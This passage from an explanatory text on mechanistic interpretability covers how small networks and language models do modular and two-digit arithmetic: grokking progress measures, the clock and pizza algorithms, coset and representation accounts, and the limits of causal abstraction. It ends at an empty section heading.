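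These results are strong evidence that the network uses the cosines to add. They also show that the explanation describes a slightly better adder than the real network. Replacing the network's scores with the best-fitting sum of five cosines reduces its loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The part of the network that the explanation omits is small, but it accounts for most of the network's loss.

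### Grokking and progress measures

The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other 70% of pairs stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to find out what happened in between. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour:

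- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the cosine algorithm improves.
- Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are missing. It stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers, and rises as it comes to depend on the algorithm.

For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until epoch 9,400, the ordinary losses barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was building the algorithm while it kept the memorised answers. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised part. The network began to do well on new pairs only at this stage, so the jump in its performance was the end of a gradual process.

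Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, show that the training loss may reveal little about such a process. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer to add on a 31-hour clock, using update steps of a fixed length. During a period they chose in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to over 90%. They also proved that this can happen, but their proof covers only networks that start from specially constructed weights.

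According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues used the idea that two solutions compete to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising after further training on a smaller set of examples. Their experiments confirmed the prediction.

The progress measures are less useful for forecasting. Calculating them requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. They suggest a version that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest excluded loss, but it still works only for someone who already expects waves. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

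### What happens inside the MLP

Saying that this network "does a Fourier transform" describes little more than its first step, looking up some cosines and sines. Combining them is harder because ReLU neurons don't multiply, and Nanda and colleagues left open how the MLP layer does it.

Yip and colleagues filled this gap with their numerical-integration account of a network that adds modulo 59 and whose attention always averages the two inputs. Researchers call this the "pizza" version of the algorithm. The average of two points on a circle lies at the angle ω(a + b)/2, and it is closer to the centre when the points are further apart. The MLP therefore has to double the angle to get ω(a + b).

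Each neuron has a phase φ, which determines the direction it responds to most strongly. Apart from a scaling factor, its activation is ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)], and it adds to the score of answer c in proportion to cos(ωc + 2φ). The second phase is twice the first, and in the trained network this relation holds almost exactly. The integral that many such neurons together approximate is:

∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos ω(a + b − c), with φ running from −π to π

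The right-hand side is the score from step 3, apart from the ⅔. To check the identity, let θ = φ + ω(a + b)/2 and δ = ω(a + b − c). ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, which leaves

∫ cos θ · cos(2θ − δ) dθ, with θ running from −π/2 to π/2

The second cosine equals cos 2θ · cos δ + sin 2θ · sin δ. The sin 2θ term integrates to zero because it takes opposite values on the two sides of zero. The remaining term integrates to ⅔ cos δ, because the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ is ⅔.

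The two cosine expressions, evaluated at a neuron's phase, give the height of that neuron's rectangle, and the overall strength of its connections gives the width.

The error bound follows from this picture. ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and only the |x|/2 term contributes to the integral. The slope limit of 2 applies to that term, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. Over a rectangle of width w centred on its neuron, the error is at most w²/2. With n equal rectangles around the circle, the total error is at most 2π²/n. With a hundred neurons, the error would be below 0.2, compared with an average area of 0.85.

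The trained network's neurons are much less evenly spaced than that. Yip and colleagues proved error bounds of 48% to 70% of the average area, depending on the frequency, but when they ran every input, the measured error was only 3–5%. The bounds are loose because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel in a way that nobody knows how to calculate efficiently.

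Under this account, the scores should be weak when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because the averaged point is then close to the centre, but the real scores hardly weaken. A formula that includes the weakening explains 86% of their variance, and one that leaves it out explains 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a fainter wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency, which supports the right answer just where the main wave is weak. Someone who dismissed the fainter waves as noise would wrongly predict weak scores for these pairs.

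In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, as the account requires. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the integration error was below 10% for 82% of them. The account therefore holds for typical networks of this kind, but not for all of them.

*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) tests whether the MLP in the original 113-hour network combines positions as in step 2 when the inputs move slightly off the points that represent actual input numbers. Under the ideal formula, moving one input around a tiny circle moves the result around a tiny circle. In the network, the result typically follows an ellipse about twice as long as it is wide, and in 1–21% of the sampled places, depending on the frequency, it goes round in the opposite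 direction. "The MLP multiplies" is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if someone slightly changed the embeddings, though these findings don't contradict the algorithm, because the network never receives such inputs in normal use.

### Why training finds waves

Many sets of weights would solve the task, and some of them involve no waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. Among weights of the same total size (by a particular measure), they looked for those with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong one. They proved that in a wide enough network, the weights with the largest margin give every neuron a single frequency and use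 every frequency at least once. This explains why wave-based weights are a good solution, but not how training reaches them.

Recent theory explains much of how training produces these waves. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive the waves from the training data without assuming them. For a fixed a, the right answer is always b shifted by a hours. A wave is the only kind of pattern that stays the same after any shift, except for its phase. As a result, while the weights are still small, each frequency within each neuron grows or shrinks independently of the others.

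A neuron in these networks has three sets of weights, one for each input and one for the output. At a given frequency, each set grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so a small initial advantage quickly becomes a large one. Weight decay shrinks all three sets. If none of a neuron's frequencies grows fast enough to overcome this decay in time, the neuron's weights shrink toward zero.

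Wang and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay after replacing 10% of the training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything, including the false labels, and got none of the new pairs right. With a moderate amount, it learned to add and did not fit the false labels, but with twice as much it learned nothing.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, find that a frequency is favored to become dominant if it happens to start out large, with an output phase near twice its input phase. Training then makes the output phase exactly twice the input phase, as the integral requires.

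They also calculate what a full set of such neurons computes, again with squaring in place of ReLU. Each neuron's contribution contains the right score plus unwanted terms, most of which cancel when the phases are evenly spread. Two false peaks remain, at a + a and b + b, each half as high as the true one. When adding 3 and 5 on the seven-hour clock, such a network would give 1 the highest score, with smaller peaks at 6 and 3.

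The analysis implies that only the symmetric part of the neurons' response matters, the part that is the same for x and −x. He et al. confirmed this by replacing the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. With |x| or x², the network still got every answer right. With x or x³, which have no symmetric part, its accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among the 23 possible answers.

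All this theory is about networks without attention, and much of it covers only early training, so for the transformer it is a plausible account rather than a proof. It does suggest that the cosines are less alien than they look, because they come from the regularity of clock arithmetic. Other operations have their own regularities. Nguyen (2026) found in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that networks trained on modular multiplication looked disorderly only because researchers had viewed them in the basis that suits addition.

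### The case under each view

Part of this explanation uses human concepts. Turning a dial is a task concept, since anyone who can read a clock adds hours that way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the circuit in these terms, with 55 + 71 going once around the circle and landing on 13. Using five dials that turn at different speeds takes a few more minutes to learn. A person who has learned it can make predictions, for instance that a network left with only frequency 14 would most easily confuse answers that are 8 apart. But the dials don't explain the MLP. Nothing people know about clocks corresponds to a rectangle under a curve, and a new word for that rectangle would only name a step in a piece of calculus.

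For those who think identifying the algorithm is enough, the evidence here is about as strong as it gets. Researchers can name the procedure, match its steps to parts of the network, and test the match by intervening. But no one explained how an MLP layer could carry out its part of the computation until 2024, and that explanation was for a different version of the network. The match also depends on which interventions are allowed. It holds when whole frequencies are removed, but the results of Fuentes and colleagues suggest that it would fail under small changes to the embeddings. In causal abstraction terms, the map ω has to exclude those small changes.

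Nanda and colleagues' account doesn't meet ARC's standard. They established the network's loss by running it on the inputs, and they got the coefficients of the five cosines by fitting to its outputs. Yip and colleagues' bound comes closer, since they deduced it from the network's weights. Computing it takes on the order of 70,000 steps, compared with around 230 million multiplications to run their MLP layer on every pair of inputs. But the bound guarantees only that one layer's result is off by no more than about half, which is much weaker than a mechanistic estimate of a loss as small as 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

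This case is less useful in practice than its fame suggests. Nobody needs a transformer for modular addition, and Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures are specific to this task. The progress measures are the most practical result, but simpler signals provide some of the same information. The sum of the squared weights, which can be computed without knowing the algorithm, also fell smoothly while the circuit formed and sharply during the cleanup. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan repeatedly fitted a new output layer to their networks' hidden activations, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the networks themselves did. The method gives earlier warning of the jump than test accuracy does, and it requires no Fourier analysis. However, it doesn't show what the network is about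 to learn, which might be the main thing researchers want to know on a less familiar task.

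## Whether a network has one correct algorithm

Explaining a network by naming its algorithm assumes that there is a fact about which algorithm it runs. That assumption seems safe for the bid network, where three guesses about the first neuron predicted three different outputs and only one was right. But researchers have published conflicting accounts of networks that are not much more complicated, including ones trained on modular addition, modular multiplication, or composing permutations.

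### Clock and pizza

Nanda and colleagues' network adds by turning around a circle. Yip and colleagues' network averages the positions of the two inputs and then doubles the angle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, discovered the averaging method and gave both methods their names. On a circle with frequency k, the methods give answer c these scores, with ω = 2πk/p as before:

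clock: cos ω(a + b − c)
pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos ω(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the averaged point from the centre. For 3 + 5 on the seven-hour clock, it is 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90 at the three frequencies. The right answer therefore scores 1.75 in total instead of 3, still well above the 0.22 of the best wrong answers. But on an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8. These pairs have different sums, but a pizza algorithm with only that circle can't distinguish them.

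The pizza algorithm has the advantage of not needing multiplication. It can use absolute values instead, each of which two ReLU neurons can compute, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues show that |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t, so a few absolute values are enough to double an angle approximately. Trained networks instead use numerical integration, which is more elaborate.

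To tell the methods apart, Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that add on a 59-hour clock. One had ordinary attention, and the other always gave both inputs equal weight. Both learned the task, and both arranged the numbers in circles, so neither their answers nor a glance at their embeddings would separate them. Three other tests did:

- Nudging the inputs. An average changes in the same way whichever of the two embeddings one nudges, but in a product, the effect of nudging one depends on the other. Zhong and colleagues calculated which small change to each embedding would most increase an answer's score. The changes for the two inputs had a similarity of 99% in the equal-weight network and 33% in the ordinary one.
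- Comparing pairs with the same difference. In a pizza, the right answer's score should depend on a − b. In the equal-weight network, the score varied only 0.17 times as much among pairs with the same difference as it did overall. In the ordinary network, the figure was 0.85.
- Removing circles. With only one circle left, the equal-weight network got 33% of sums right, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula 75%. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

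These are good tests because the two accounts predict different results. They show that the equal-weight network uses the pizza algorithm and that the ordinary one at least does not.

Other networks are harder to classify. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers whose attention blended the ordinary and equal-weight kinds. The method switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, but networks near the boundary may use a clock on some circles and a pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had clearly circular embeddings, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study, so it is unclear whether most of the networks they trained use either method.

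A pizza can also come to resemble a clock. Zhong and colleagues noticed that their pizzas had extra circles, each of which adds a multiple of

−cos ω(a − b) · cos ω(a + b − c)

to the score. This helps the right answer when a and b are on opposite sides of the main circle, which is where the pizza needs help. If the extra term has half the strength of the main one, the factor in front of cos ω(a + b − c) stays between 0.5 and 0.75 instead of falling to 0. The extra circles had little effect on Zhong and colleagues' network, but they are much like the fainter waves that kept the scores in Yip and colleagues' network nearly level. The same-difference test, which Zhong and colleagues consider decisive, might classify that network as a clock, although its attention layer can't multiply anything.

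### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. That algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a sum modulo a large number into sums modulo smaller ones.

Since 91 = 7 × 13, for instance, a 91-hour clock breaks into a 7-hour clock and a 13-hour clock. In the sum 50 + 51, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 7, so the answer must leave 3. That makes it one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. When divided by 13, they leave 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 on the 13-hour clock, so the answer must also be one of 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 or 88. Only 10 is on both lists, and it equals 50 + 51 − 91.

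Waves can do this sorting. On the 91-hour clock, a wave with frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds identically to 3, 10, 17 and every seventh number after that. Mathematicians call such a set a coset.

A clock with a prime number of hours can't be divided into smaller clocks, but waves can still sort its numbers approximately. On Nanda and colleagues' 113-hour clock, a wave with frequency 14 takes nearly the same value at numbers that are 8 apart, so a neuron that responds strongly to 0 responds almost as strongly to 8, a little less to 16, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers like this an approximate coset. Each frequency gives a different approximate coset for the answer, and the right answer is the number that best fits all of them.

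This explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network on an n-hour clock adds up m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies, and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with a probability of at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm. The right answer itself scores m. For an even chance of a lead of at least a tenth of that on the 113-hour clock, the formula requires four frequencies. A clock with ten times as many hours needs only about two more. In computer scientists' notation, the number of frequencies is O(log n). By McCracken and colleagues' account, the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight. In their own experiments, the number grew roughly as the logarithm of n across clocks of very different sizes.

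They also replaced the input to each neuron with the wave, or sum of waves, that fitted it best. Accuracy mostly didn't fall, whether the network was a clock, a pizza or a plain MLP. This is surprising for the clocks, because the fitted input to a first-layer neuron is one wave in a plus another in b, without any product of the two. If the network still works, the products that Nanda and colleagues found in the attention layer can't be essential to these networks, and the ReLU neurons must be able to multiply. That would make the clock and the pizza more alike than they appear from their formulas.

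The approximate version is very loose. The definition allows runs of any length, and a neuron that is active whenever its wave is positive is active for about half of the numbers on the clock, so nearly any method that uses waves would fit. Unlike the clock and pizza formulas, it also can't predict which sums a network with one circle will get wrong. The abstract algorithm is best seen as a less detailed description of the same networks, which correctly describes what they share but leaves out their differences. It doesn't explain everything they share, either. Some one-layer networks without trainable embeddings use every possible frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful.

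### Representations and cosets

The dispute about shuffles was sharper because both teams studied the same kind of network. The network has one hidden layer and receives two shuffles of five cards. It must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one and then the other. There are 120 possible shuffles, and so 14,400 pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), proposed that the network uses representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every shuffle in such a way that combining two shuffles corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives answer c the score

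tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer. For additions on a clock, the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by an angle θ has a trace of 2 cos θ. The clock algorithm is therefore a special case, with frequencies in the role of representations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort shuffles into cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1. One neuron works like this:

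1. It looks up where the first shuffle moves the card in place 5. Places 1 to 5 count as −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4.
2. It looks up which place the second shuffle takes a card from to fill place 1. Here, places 1 to 5 count as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.
3. It adds the two numbers and applies ReLU.

If the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 2, and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 1, the numbers are −2 and 2, which cancel. If the second shuffle instead moves a card to place 1 from a different place, the total is not zero. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, but a second neuron with all the signs reversed gives a positive output for those. Both neurons therefore output zero only when the combined shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 1. Neurons for all 25 pairs of places identify the combined shuffle by ruling out the alternatives.

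The network's scores can't show which account is correct, because the two accounts differ only in how the network computes those scores. In the simplest representation for this task, the trace of a shuffle is one less than the number of cards it leaves in place. The formula with the trace therefore counts the cards that c sends to the right place and subtracts one. Counting the cosets of this kind that c shares with the right answer gives the same total before the subtraction.

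Stander and colleagues tested their coset account with interventions. When they swapped the embeddings of the two inputs, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 1%. Reversing the signs of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value greatly reduced the loss. The coset account predicts all of these results, and Stander and colleagues argued that the representation account doesn't predict the improvement from the absolute value.

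But the same interventions give similar results in a network that can't be using cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried them on networks that add on a 53-hour clock. Since 53 is prime, that clock has no cosets apart from single numbers and the whole clock. Swapping the embeddings still reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 3.9%, reversing one sign still reduced it to 0%, and the absolute value still lowered the loss. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it. (McCracken and colleagues might reply that the 53-hour network uses approximate cosets, so it should behave similarly. That would still leave the experiment unable to show that a network uses exact ones.)

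Wu and colleagues then found structure that both teams had missed. Imagine four cards as the corners of a tetrahedron. Every shuffle of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto one another. The matrices for these movements are a representation, and the shuffles that move a given corner to the same place are a coset. Five cards work the same way, but the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron deals with one pair of corners, u and v, and the group of neurons gives answer c the score

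−Σ [u · ρ(c)v] · ReLU[u · ρ(a)w − w · ρ(b)v],

where the sum runs over all pairs of corners and w is a fixed direction that the network has learned. The matrices only rearrange the corners, so they also only rearrange the terms of the sum. For the right answer, this turns the score into

−Σ [u · v] · ReLU[w · (u − v)].

The product u · v is largest when u and v are the same corner. The ReLU is zero in that case, so the right answer avoids the largest penalties.

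On this account, both teams had described the neurons correctly but incompletely. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights fit their description if and only if the weights fit both earlier descriptions. Their account also explains why networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest suitable set of points has 5 members for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so a complete set of neurons needs 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one.

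Wu and colleagues checked their account by using it to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 100 trained networks, rather than relying on interventions. For each network, they built an idealised version that follows the formula exactly. They could check this version with a single input because all inputs to it are equivalent. They then put an upper bound on how far the real network could differ from it. For 45 of the networks, this proved an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. The coset account gave a lower bound of 0% for every network, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

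For about half of the networks, the new account also proved nothing. Wu and colleagues examined these networks and found that many actually depart from the formula. In some, w differs from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairs of corners are missing. All 100 networks fit the descriptions in terms of representations and cosets, so those descriptions do not capture a real difference between networks that learned the same task.

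### Modular multiplication

Networks that do modular multiplication seemed to have no simple algorithm. Furuta and colleagues had reported that transformers trained on this task use all frequencies, and Doshi and colleagues had worked out a set of weights for it that also uses them all. Nguyen argues that the waves in these networks are simple when the numbers are put in a different order.

The trick is the one behind slide rules, which multiply numbers by adding their logarithms. On a seven-hour clock, the powers of 3 run through every number except zero:

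| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the clock | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The power of 3 that produces a number is that number's discrete logarithm, and 3 is called the generator. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their logarithms, 2 and 3, to get 5. The number with logarithm 5 is 5, which is correct because 2 × 6 = 12, and 12 is 5 on a seven-hour clock. The logarithms go around a six-hour clock. For 4 × 5, they add up to 9, which is 3 on that clock, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6, so the answer is 6.

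Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply on the 113-hour clock, using the same architecture and training settings as Nanda and colleagues. The model's embedding contained every frequency in similar amounts when the numbers were in their usual order, but four frequencies stood out when they were ordered by discrete logarithm. Nguyen counts a neuron as tuned to a frequency if more than 85% of the energy in its activations is at that frequency. None of the 512 MLP neurons met this standard in the usual order, but 496 did after the reordering.

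The four frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56, on a clock with 112 hours because zero has no logarithm. Since 112 isn't prime, some waves sort the logarithms into exact cosets. Frequency 56 alternates with every step, so it only separates even logarithms from odd ones, which is the same as separating squares from non-squares on the 113-hour clock. Frequency 8 repeats every 14 steps and frequency 2 every 56. Only frequency 47 gives every number its own position. McCracken and colleagues found a similar preference for exact cosets in networks that add on a 66-hour clock.

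Nguyen reordered the numbers according to the task rather than searching for an order that suited the network. Such a search could be a form of cheating, since sorting can make a random column of numbers look smooth. The task determines the order up to a choice among 48 generators, and choosing a different generator only relabels the four frequencies.

However, all of this evidence concerns what the network represents. Nguyen examined the embedding's frequencies, the neurons' tuning and the main directions of variation in the embedding, but reported no ablation or patching. The claim that the network then adds the logarithms using the clock algorithm's identities rests on its resemblance to Nanda and colleagues' network, and the pizza algorithm might produce similar patterns. A useful test would be to move an input forward one logarithmic step on all four circles. If Nguyen is right, the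 network should answer as though that input were three times as large. Nguyen found the same kind of waves for ten different clocks, and in about 80% of networks trained from different starting points on the 113-hour clock, but what the other 20% do is unknown.

### When too many explanations fit

In these disputes, each team worked with one or two candidate explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could check every candidate of a given type. They asked whether interpretability's standards determine an explanation uniquely, just as data can determine the parameters of a model that statisticians call identifiable.

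One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is, and return true if either check passes.

The team first searched the network for circuits and found many that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit allowed several consistent interpretations of which logical step each neuron performed. They then searched the network for matches to two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms matched it in every patching experiment, and each did so in more than one place.

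XOR has only four possible inputs, so few cases could rule out an explanation. A larger task would rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique, since someone who only wants to predict and control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. That seems right as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions in the cases that person cares about.

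Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. It concerns causal abstraction, the test that compares interventions on a network with interventions on an algorithm. Researchers usually restrict the map between activations and variables to simple changes of basis, such as rotations, but the definition doesn't require this. The paper shows that without a restriction, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild conditions. Roughly, a layer's activations must still distinguish every input, and changing them must be able to produce every output.

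The bid network shows how this can happen. Patching refuted the guess that its first neuron means "a wins" and that the network then copies out a. If a third hidden neuron stored a but had no effect on the output, the hidden layer would always contain both bids. A researcher could then define a complicated map that reads the bids, works out who won, and treats the result as a variable. To set this variable to "a wins" in a run on 2 and 5, the map has to choose activations that make the network output 2, such as 2 and 0 in the original neurons. The refuted guess would now pass, because the map itself works out the winner and chooses activations that give the expected output. This isn't possible in the original bid network, where bids of 2 and 5 leave 0 and 5 in the neurons, and a can't be recovered from those values.

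Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this happens in practice. In one task, a language model has to name who receives something, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With flexible enough maps, models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task in 100% of patching experiments, although they had learned nothing. On the task with two pairs of shapes that Geiger and colleagues had used, random networks matched in over 80%.

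Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction isn't enough without an assumption about how networks store information. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but some networks seem to store information in ways that no linear map can read. In their experiments, however, simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect match as a language model trained. This suggests that we can learn something about the network from how complicated the map has to be, even if we can't from the match alone.

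In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) look for something that a network determines uniquely. They treat its layers as steps in time and fit a matrix that predicts a set of measurements at each layer from those at the layer before. The matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how different patterns grow or fade from layer to layer, don't depend on the choice of basis. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the error of an estimate from M samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, and they observed this rate in one of the three language models they tested. But the directions corresponding to the eigenvalues were worse than a standard statistical method at predicting the effects of ablations in the paper's sentence task. Dhor and Chen conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". A unique description is of little use as an explanation if it doesn't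 show what the network is doing.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend better experiments instead. They argue that showing a part matters doesn't show what it does. For example, temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The immediate effect occurred partly because silencing the region disturbed others. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation they think a part performs, then find an intervention for which rival accounts predict different results. They report no experiments, but the 53-hour clock is a good example of what they warn against.

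### What would settle a dispute

Many rival accounts of a network's algorithm are compatible because they describe the same computation in more or less detail. If one person says that a network narrows down the answer with waves and another says that it averages two points on a circle, both can be right. People who claim to have found a network's algorithm should therefore state the level of detail they are describing. In causal abstraction, this means specifying the interventions under which the algorithm is supposed to match the network.

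When two accounts do conflict, a fair test would have four parts:

1. Each side describes its algorithm in enough detail to predict the result of an intervention, as the clock and pizza formulas do.
2. Each side fixes its map from activations to variables before the test, or accepts a penalty for the map's length. Gauderis and colleagues' description-length score could be extended to do this. A map that contains the whole algorithm would then gain nothing from a perfect match.
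3. The researchers run interventions for which the predictions differ, on inputs that neither side used to fit its map.
4. They repeat the test on networks that can't be running either algorithm, such as networks with random weights. If those pass too, the test is too weak.

If two accounts remain and are equally short, there may be no further fact about which one the network really uses, just as there is no fact about whether 3 or another generator is the real one in Nguyen's network. This is compatible with the view that identifying the algorithm is enough for an explanation. That view requires an algorithm that supports correct predictions about interventions, and two algorithms that support the same predictions meet this requirement equally well.

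A harder problem is that such a test can only compare accounts that someone has proposed. Stander and colleagues had many advantages, by their own account, including access to every possible input, a small network and a task that mathematicians understand very well. They still overlooked structure that Wu and colleagues found a year later. In a language model, researchers can't list every input, and the correct account may not be among those proposed.

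## How language models add, and what they say they do

Two-digit addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers can run a language model on every input, since there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Language models learn addition while learning to predict text, unlike the networks that add on a clock, which were trained only on arithmetic. Addition in language models is therefore a good test of whether clean algorithms also appear outside toy networks.

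### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with six to eight billion parameters on 10,000 sums. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

In all three, a number's activations place it on four circles and along a straight line. Counting up by one goes all the way around the first circle in 2 steps, and around the others in 5, 10 and 100, so the circle with period 10 tracks the last digit. The researchers call the whole arrangement a helix, the name for a curve that goes around a circle while moving along a line. Nine values describe the position of a number a: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each period T.

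To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, patched in the right number's position on the helix, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. Patching in the full activation of 4,096 numbers raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, a standard nine-number statistical summary by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

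Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J then does something like the clock algorithm:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helix positions of a and b to the last token.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix position of a + b.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that position into scores for the possible answers.

For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 starts at 6, turns by 9 steps and ends at 5. The circle with period 100 starts at 36, turns by 59 steps and ends at 95. This involves no carrying, because neither circle represents the tens separately. All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, and the line has to distinguish them.

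When the researchers added numbers using only the best-fitting line in GPT-J's activations, they got under 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets over 80%. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a small error gives the wrong number, whereas they are far apart on the small circles.

The second step is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that computation. They found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts when the rest were frozen at their averages. When they replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves, GPT-J did roughly 75% as well as with the real inputs. The helix position of the sum had a weaker effect in Llama, and they think Llama probably uses other methods too.

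### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama3 models, and concluded that language models have no robust algorithm for arithmetic. They tested all four operations on numbers up to 300. In Llama3-8B, they used patching to find a circuit of MLP layers and a few attention heads that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough in each of the later MLP layers.

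Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when both numbers are the same. Several such rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds a little to the score of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They examined 3,200 neurons for each operation, and an automatic test matched 91% of them to at least one rule.

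The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the matches could be due to chance. For a rule that covered k problems, a neuron counted as a match if the rule covered at least 60% of the k problems that activated the neuron most. About half of all problems start with an even number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would score around 50% on the rule "the first number is even", and there were hundreds of other rules it could match.

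The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems the rule covers, and by less on other problems. The researchers could also predict which neurons a particular problem depends on. Removing neurons whose rules apply to the problem did far more damage than removing the same number whose rules don't. They wrongly expected the model to fail where too few rules apply. The problems it got wrong had more applicable rules on average, but those rules gave the right answer slightly less support.

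### Whether the two accounts conflict

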